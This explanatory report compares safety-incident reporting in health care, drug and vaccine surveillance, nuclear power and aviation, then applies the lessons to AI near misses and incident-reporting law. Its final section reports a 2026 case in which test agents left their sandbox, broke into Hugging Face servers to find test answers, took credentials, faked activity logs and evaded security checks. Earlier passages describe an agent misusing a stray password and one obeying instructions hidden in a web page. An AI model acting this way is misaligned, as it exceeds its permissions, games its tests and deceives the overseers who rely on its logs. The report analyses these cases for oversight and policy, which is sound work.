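England shut down its National Reporting and Learning System on 30 June 2024 and replaced it with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Staff can now record events directly or through software that uploads them in real time, and patients can submit records too. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares average monthly records from before the main changeover with those from the first six months after it:

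| Physical harm | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm really increased this much. Under the old system, someone checked the harm ratings before the hospital uploaded its records, usually weeks after the event. Now staff submit records immediately and may not know the new form well, and different kinds of organisation contribute. This explanation is a judgement, but it is more plausible than a sudden doubling of deaths.

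Severity ratings would not have prevented this mistake. The total in the table rose by only 13%, so an index that gave more weight to deaths would have shown a much larger misleading increase than the plain count did.

Most of the changes concern how data are collected and analysed. NHS England says in *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service* that the service will offer machine learning, easier access and better feedback to staff once it is fully functional. These changes may help, but addressing Macrae's main complaint falls to a different institution, the independent national investigator that England has had since 2017, now called the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. It studies safety problems that affect the whole health service, and the law protects what staff tell it.

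In 2025 a government review proposed moving the investigator's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) reports that patient safety managers objected that staff might speak less openly to a regulator, even if the legal protections stayed the same. US pilots had reacted the same way to the FAA's first reporting programme in 1975. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, and its updated fact sheet, *Health Bill* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), confirms that the investigator will keep its legal status.

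### Drugs and vaccines

Drug regulators also depend on spontaneous reports, which require only a suspicion that a drug was responsible. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors and patients can report to the scheme or, in the US, to the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). US rules also require drug companies to pass on the reports they receive.

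Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports such a system receives. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change it received more than 1,400, many of them following television and newspaper stories, although tests found that the active ingredient was the same. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, and expecting symptoms can itself produce them. But the hundredfold increase in reports does not show that harm from the drug rose by the same amount.

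A few reports can be enough to justify action. Between late 1998 and July 1999, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies who had been given the new rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. Babies sometimes develop this condition without any vaccine, so the reports could not show that RotaShield was the cause. The US health authorities suspended their recommendation anyway and commissioned studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated babies, which confirmed the link. Later estimates, made after the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine, put the risk at about one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated babies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites VAERS as an example of adverse event reporting, and the RotaShield case shows that such reports can help identify a harm when someone can test them quickly.

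Researchers use the Vaccine Safety Datalink to run those tests. Since 1990 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has worked with large US health care organisations whose records show who received a vaccine and who later needed treatment. Researchers can therefore calculate the rate of a health problem among vaccinated people and compare it with the rate among other people, or among the same people at another time. For new vaccines, they repeat the comparison every week and adjust the statistics for the repeated testing.

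In 2008 this revealed a problem with a single-injection vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Toddlers who received it had about twice as many fever-related seizures in the following week or so as those who got the same protection in two injections, or about one extra seizure per 2,300 doses. Such seizures are common at that age, so a doctor who saw one would have had little reason to suspect the vaccine. The FDA's Sentinel system applies a similar approach to drugs, largely using insurance claims.

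Health records miss people who never seek treatment, and even millions of records may contain too few cases of a very rare side effect. They are also of little use for harms that nobody has thought to look for, and spontaneous reports are most valuable for these.

### AI in the medical device database

The FDA collects reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. A manufacturer and a hospital sometimes both report the same event. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) removes reports with identical text but warns that near-duplicates remain.

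MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) analyses 8,617 reports on catheters that remove blood clots, so it uses the number of years each manufacturer appears in the data as a substitute for usage. The paper therefore offers only relative rankings, not the probability of a complication, and notes that manufacturers also differ in how readily they report.

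Reports about AI-enabled devices, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans, go into the same database. Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic assessment of these reports, covering about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, an average of about one per device, but a few products accounted for most of them. A device may have no reports because it is safe, because hospitals seldom use it, or because nobody has noticed its mistakes.

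Many of the reports were also incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined four important fields and found that the share of missing entries varied widely between them. It counted "Not applicable" as a completed entry, so the reports may contain even less usable information than those shares suggest. The paper concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

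More complete forms would solve only part of the problem. MAUDE suits reports of failures like a pump stopping or a catheter snapping. But suppose a program misses 8% of fractures at the hospital where its developer tested it and 12% at another hospital with different scanners. Each missed fracture would look like an error a radiologist could make, and only a comparison across hundreds of scans would reveal the higher miss rate. The coding scheme is also crude. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes 27 top-level categories of device problem, one of which covers all software, so a frozen screen and a wrong prediction can get the same code.

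Of 266 MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2015 to October 2021, 16% described actual harm to a patient, while two-thirds described a hazard. That mix is reasonable for a system meant to give early warning, but it means the number of reports does not measure how many patients were injured.

Hospitals could learn more by investigating individual cases. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts for AI the meetings at which doctors discuss deaths and complications. Reviewers use its form to record which version and settings of the AI were active, what data it received, whether people used it for its approved purpose, and whether the prompts, outputs and timestamps survive. They also record who can fix the problem, since a hospital may be able to change its own workflow but not the vendor's model. Without such logs, even a well-staffed investigation may be unable to reconstruct the event, which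 may itself count as a weakness in the hospital's controls.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the rising water level in one part of the system and cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was not damaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could be disastrous, but the warning did not reach the operators of other plants. On 28 March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

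Like the airlines before the crash of TWA Flight 514, the nuclear industry had failed to tell other crews about one crew's narrow escape. It now has two main channels for sharing such information. The first is reporting to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Plants must telephone the NRC within hours of an urgent event and send a written report on other significant events within 60 days, with an analysis of the cause and the planned repairs. The NRC publishes these reports. When it revised the rules for written reports in 1984, it dropped many minor events and asked for more detail on the rest, much as Macrae later recommended for hospitals.

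The second channel is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded nine months after the accident and every US nuclear operator joined. INPO studies events from all plants and sends out warnings and recommendations. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches crews at work and checks, among other things, whether the plant has acted on earlier warnings. Its report is confidential, so plant staff have less reason to hide problems than if the report went to the press.

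INPO also grades each plant, and chief executives learn the results in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so poor grades cost money. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the companies as hostages of each other. If an accident causes more damage than the owner's insurance covers, US law can require every other reactor owner to contribute, currently more than $150 million per reactor. A serious accident anywhere could also turn the public against all the companies.

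Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. INPO had identified the problem in its confidential reviews, but the company acted only after a public regulator used its power to close the plant.

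Both channels can also miss a serious fault. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years despite repeated visits by NRC inspectors and INPO teams.

No US commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979, a span of about 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this is strong evidence only that the rate is below one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years. With some 94 reactors, a rate just below that limit would still mean a meltdown roughly every 16 years. Operators also gained better training, simulators and equipment over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the record is due to reporting and peer review. Better evidence that the system works is that a warning from one plant now reaches the others,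 and someone visits them to see what they did about it.

### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between these industries would exist under any reporting system. Airline crashes and reactor accidents are rare and obvious, whereas harm in hospitals is common and often resembles the patient's original illness. Pilots' mistakes can also endanger the pilots themselves, while doctors' mistakes injure other people, one at a time.

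Follow-up on reports seems to matter most among the things organisers can control. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot and alert whoever can correct a chart, and INPO checks whether plants have followed its advice. Many hospitals have had no investigators and nobody to ask what changed. It also helps if the person who receives a report cannot punish the reporter, though somebody else must be able to force a change. INPO had the NRC's backing at Peach Bottom. By contrast, US hospitals failed to make two-thirds of the legally required reports in the inspector general's sample.

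A reporting system also needs a second source that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as flight recorders, patient records or vaccination data. England's health service could not tell from its reports alone whether deaths had doubled or staff had filled in a new form differently.

Shared risk is the hardest condition for AI companies to copy. In 1979 most US electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they didn't risk losing customers by helping another company run its reactor safely. AI companies compete for the same users, and a detailed account of a failure could reveal how a product works. Rival airlines do exchange safety data, but under agreements that limit how regulators and competitors can use it, and they know that a crash at one airline frightens passengers on all of them. When a chatbot is in the news over a harmful reply, rival companies may gain customers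 instead.

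## Near misses and high-reliability organisations

Other crews had already survived the failures that led to the crash of TWA Flight 514 and the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Stories like these are the usual reason for collecting near misses. But people find them by starting from an accident and looking back, so they do not show how often a near miss leads to nothing. The general argument has four premises:

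1. Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so an organisation can learn from them sooner.
2. They have the same causes as accidents.
3. Somebody can detect them.
4. Somebody acts on them.

The first is nearly always true, although the number of near misses depends on how close to harm an event must come to count as one. The other three are less certain.

### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known figures come from Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry and published them in the 1930s. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that, out of 330 workplace events, 300 injured nobody, 29 caused minor injuries and one caused a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the less serious events would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

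Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reports this criticism and a second one, that the categories were too vague for anyone to repeat the count. A later pyramid has four layers in the ratio 600:30:10:1, so the numbers depend partly on how people sort events.

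For prevention, the causes matter more than the ratio. Suppose a factory has 300 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and three gas leaks, each with a 1 in 30 chance. The slips account for 0.03 expected deaths a year and the leaks for 0.1. Halving the slips would cut near misses by about half but expected deaths by only 12%. Halving the leaks would cut expected deaths by 38% and hardly change the number of near misses.

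After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, US investigators concluded that a plant's injury rates do not effectively predict its risk of a catastrophe. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) cites that finding along with Bellamy's study of 23,000 serious incidents. Bellamy found that frequent minor incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard, so a small gas leak may warn of an explosion but a sprained ankle does not.

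Yorio and colleagues' own results are more favourable to Heinrich. They followed 24,910 US mines from 2006 to 2017 and adjusted for hours worked. Each additional near miss in one year was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event in the next, so ten more would correspond to odds about a third higher. Such figures depend heavily on mine size. In Yorio and Moore's overlapping sample, the increase per near miss fell from 8% to 2% when they adjusted for hours worked and other injuries.

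The near misses in both studies were events that mines must report by law, such as roof falls and unplanned explosions. The results therefore support collecting serious near misses but offer little evidence about trivial ones. Yorio and colleagues cite research in other industries that found the opposite pattern. In construction, efforts to bring injury numbers close to zero were associated with more deaths, and among airlines, more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths. One explanation is that pressure to show low numbers leads people to hide problems.

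### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the charted height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below aeroplanes landing on runway 33, and closer if it strayed over the water. Controllers relied on pilots to see each other's aircraft and keep clear.

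In March 2025 the NTSB announced that there had been 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. FlightGlobal quoted the board's chair as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, confirms the number but attributes it to radar data, which makes the count more trustworthy. The report also lists what the other systems had recorded:

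| Source | Period | Events near the airport | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 |
| NASA's ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss system | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar, under 1 nautical mile and 400 feet apart | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
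| Radar, under 1,500 feet and 200 feet apart | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |

In the last two rows, the first distance is horizontal and the second vertical. The 15,214 encounters include the 85 very close ones. Pilots also filed 85 reports, but the match is a coincidence.

Over the same period the airport had 944,179 commercial operations, so about one in 62 involved an encounter under the wider definition. Many of these may have been routine, since the rules allowed pilots to keep apart by sight and the radar data do not show whether they were doing so. About one in 11,100 operations involved a very close encounter. The report gives this share as 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.

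All 85 encounters ended safely, but this was weak evidence that the next one would, and it could not show that the margin was adequate. By the rule of three, 85 safe outcomes rule out only a collision risk above about 3.5% per encounter. At 26 encounters a year, a 3.5% risk would mean almost one collision a year. The true risk was surely lower, because helicopters had used the route for many years without a collision.

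The near misses were thus frequent and detectable, and at least some shared their causes with the later accident. Pilots and controllers had cited runway 33, poor radio communication and helicopters flying above their permitted height. They had also described how hard it was for one controller to handle both helicopters and airliners, as one was doing on the night of the collision.

The Air Current recounts an almost identical event at the same place on 24 May 2013. A controller told a helicopter to pass behind a regional jet but accidentally turned the helicopter the wrong way, and the jet had to abandon its landing. A group of tower controllers then proposed moving or removing that section of the route. Homendy (2026) reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that members of the group recalled no feedback from senior managers on why they did not adopt the proposal.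 The FAA also rejected a proposal to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, on the grounds that "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground.

The FAA had software to detect risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 around the airport, and reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers mainly considered whether anyone had broken a rule, and two aircraft could pass very close together without a violation.

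Other organisations had only some of the information. The airline could not see the radar data. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety, so it did not know how often they flew too high. A later analysis of 523 flights along that part of the route found that 49% had exceeded the height limit at least once. Helicopter operators often never learned that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. One operator that did find out changed its procedures.

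The pattern is easy to see now, but the FAA had many other airports to watch, and one common measure made this one look safer than average. The collision-avoidance system on airliners issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally. That rate was accurate, but it left out the airspace where the danger was greatest, because the system does not issue those instructions to descending aircraft below 900 feet. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

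The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision and almost 12 years after the 2013 near miss. The NTSB has since recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. A database would help outsiders notice a cluster, but it would not give the controllers more authority to close a route.

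### What high-reliability organisations do

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control and the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes how authority on a carrier changes with the pace of work. In quiet periods, orders pass down a strict hierarchy. When jets are landing about once a minute, whoever is closest to the problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

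High-reliability organisations also pay unusual attention to small errors. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) retells the story of a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck of the carrier Carl Vinson. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so commanders sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the sailor received a formal commendation. Everyone on board could see that admitting a mistake was safe and that the report had led to action.

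Weick and Sutcliffe later reduced such practices to five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The tower and its managers at Washington fell short on each of them:

| Habit | What staff do | At Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small error as a possible sign of a larger fault | Reviewers classified none of 874 flagged encounters as near collisions |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look beyond the most convenient explanation | Reviewers largely checked compliance with rules |
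| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of how front-line staff really work | From 2023 supervisors no longer had to log when and why they combined two control positions |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to recover from unexpected problems | Supervisors had little guidance on relieving an overloaded controller |
| Deference to expertise | Let those who know most decide, whatever their rank | Managers did not adopt the controllers' proposals |

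In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) says that FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

Yet air traffic control was one of the three organisations from which the Berkeley group developed the theory. This tower may have stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation, but the theory explains little if people apply the label because of a good safety record and withdraw it after a crash. A fair test would measure the habits first and then compare accident rates. It would also include organisations with the same habits but bad records, which researchers miss if they study only successes.

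### Perrow's objection and Sagan's test

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, but it was stuck open.

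Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are common. He also thought that the usual remedies conflict, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system but must follow central instructions at once in a tightly coupled one. The carrier studies found that crews switched between the two, which is a partial answer to this problem. Extra safety devices can also make a system more complex. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

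Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal looked like a favourable case for the Berkeley group, because the military had enormous resources and strict discipline, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

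In another case, a backup created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, commanders might have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, as they would in a Soviet attack.

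Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also explained why the military had learned less from near misses than it should have. Secrecy and fear of blame kept information from spreading, and commanders could describe a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. La Porte answered in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed good organisations could avoid accidents forever.

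With that concession, the theories are compatible on most points. Good habits can make accidents rarer, even if complexity and tight coupling keep the rate above zero. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, since a long safe period may only mean that the accident has not happened yet. The disagreement matters most when a single accident would be intolerable. Changing the design is then safer than asking people to be more careful. At Washington, safety had depended for years on pilots spotting each other in the dark, and the effective change was to remove the route.

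### Near misses in AI systems

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA counts an AI agent's significant uninstructed actions as a control incident if they breach its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Only limits that define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight count. The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

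In the earlier example, an agent used a stray password to log in to a live customer database. If the password had expired, this would have been a near miss instead of a control incident, because the agent would still have tried to exceed its task and only the failed login would have stopped it. If the agent had tried to log in because it read an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a web page, neither term would normally apply, because the guidance counts such actions as instructed even though the operator did not want them. A company therefore needs a separate record of attacks, or it will overlook weaknesses that its control near misses cannot show.

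The definition works well for an agent that does something odd once a week, but it is much harder to apply to a system whose filters block millions of outputs a day. Most of those blocks are ordinary operation rather than near misses, even though a harmful answer would otherwise have reached a user.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and 10,000 of them would lead to dangerous answers. A filter catches 99% of the dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A second, slower check catches 95% of the dangerous answers that got past the filter:

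| What happens to the answer | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Filter blocks a harmless answer | 999,900 |
| Filter blocks a dangerous answer | 9,900 |
| Second check stops a dangerous answer | 95 |
| Dangerous answer reaches a user | 5 |

The filter blocks about a million answers, 99% of them by mistake. If engineers made it slightly more sensitive, the number of blocks could rise by hundreds of thousands without any change in the danger. The 95 answers that only the last safeguard stopped are a far better set of near misses, and there are few enough for people to read. The five that reached users are at least hazards, and are incidents if they caused harm.

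A practical rule would therefore be to count an event as a near miss if it got past at least one safeguard and the last safeguard or luck prevented harm. A company should also review any block that reveals a new method of attack, and a random sample of ordinary blocks to see how often the filter is wrong. The rule assumes the safeguards are independent. If two safeguards use the same underlying model, they may miss the same harmful answers, and a log of what the second one caught will make the system look safer than it is.

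Air traffic control alerts lack such sorting. The system warns controllers about converging aircraft in the same way however serious the conflict is. Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of these warnings are nuisance alerts. In the half-hour before the collision, a warning of this kind was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. The NTSB wants the alerts to reflect severity.

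Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses, and that a high volume of alerts already burdens the people who check them. Automatic detection also misses some incidents. In a study they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies therefore need a way for staff and users to report what the software missed.

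Bellamy's result suggests keeping separate records for different hazards. A million blocked requests for bomb-making instructions are almost no help in predicting whether an agent will misuse a password. Failed logins by agents are much more relevant, though nobody has yet shown how well they predict serious control incidents.

Perrow's two properties are also useful for checking how a company deploys agents. When an agent can delete a database in seconds, its actions are tightly coupled to the damage. A one-day delay before deletions become permanent loosens that coupling and gives someone time to notice a mistake, even if nobody foresaw it. Companies could also follow the carriers' example by letting any engineer stop an agent's run without asking a manager, and thanking them even if the alarm was false. This is harder when stopping the run delays a product launch.

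### When more reports are good news

Suppose a company's AI agents cause 1,000 near misses in a year and staff report 5% of them, or 50. The company then makes reporting easier and fixes several faults. The next year there are 600 near misses, and staff report 25% of them, or 150. Reports have tripled, giving the company more cases to learn from, even though near misses have fallen by 40%.

The company can't tell from the reports alone how many near misses go unreported, but it could estimate the number by planting, say, 40 harmless test events among the agents' normal work. If staff report 10 of them, the reporting rate is about 25%, and 150 real reports imply around 600 near misses. The estimate is sound only if the planted events are about as easy to spot as the real ones, and with just 40 of them it would be rough.

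Yorio and colleagues found that near-miss reports at mines rose by 67% in the year after a fatal event, while no type of injury changed significantly. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries should probably have risen too, so much of the increase may have come from people paying closer attention. But in the same data, mines with more near misses were more likely to have a death the following year. An increase in near-miss reports is therefore reassuring only if a second measure, such as injuries or automatic logs, stays level or falls.

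An absence of reports also needs to be checked against other data. The Army's near-miss system contained 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, and none was near Washington. Pilots in the brigade whose helicopter crashed filed no hazard reports on any subject in the year before the collision, although radar data showed helicopters and airliners passing very close to each other about twice a month.

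## The duties to report AI incidents, tested on the cases of 2026

A company whose AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers may have to tell a regulator within days, or may not have to tell anyone. This depends on where the company does business, whether the model is on the market and, above all, whether anybody was hurt. Several such break-ins that came to light in 2026 were the first real test of the new reporting laws.

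### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and both depend on the term "serious incident". The Act defines it by four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

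Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The EU has postponed rules for these systems until December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed rules don't include Article 73, but they do include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice the duty to report doesn't apply to any system yet.

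Article 55 has been in force since August 2025. It requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, sets the deadlines in days. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when these powers took effect, The Next Web reported.

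California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
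3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. A California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that limited some categories to incidents with actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

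New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script*, an overview for the Center for European Policy Analysis (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
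| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay. The code adds 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches to the periods above |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk to life |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois), from 2027 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

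### Federal demands without a federal law

No US federal law specifically addresses dangerous behaviour by AI models. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) covers the general laws that might apply. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

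In early October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting, put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. The demand does not create a legal duty with a deadline and a penalty, though it may influence companies that want good relations with the government.

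The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, published in the same month, is voluntary but more precise about what companies should report, because it covers "control incidents" even when nobody outside the company is affected. Three of its ten practices are about reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Others include preserving evidence and setting up a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour.

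The agencies have not described control incidents consistently. In its announcement of the guidance, the NSA (2026) describes them as actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that the guidance does not contain. A company that relied on the announcement could therefore leave out events that stayed inside its own systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

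The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained passwords and other credentials at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. The most active model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market.

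The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, neither of which the test allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It later makes repairs and resumes testing |
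| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, makes it public |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the intrusion and disclosed this the next day, about eight weeks after the first sign of agents on the internet. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

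A reporting deadline is clear only if its starting point is clear. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If OpenAI discovered this incident on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August. If the team that saw the agents online in late May had discovered part of the same incident, the deadline would have passed in mid-June, a month before anyone broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders who responded in July did not know the significance of what that team had seen. A deadline that starts when senior managers understand an event gives a company less reason to make sure warnings reach them.

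Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report on the agents' behaviour, but under terms agreed with OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had handled the incident. An NTSB investigation of an air crash would normally cover both.

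### Below California's threshold

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers at a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

This is clearly right for the first three categories, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth is less clear. METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs and evaded automated security checks, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

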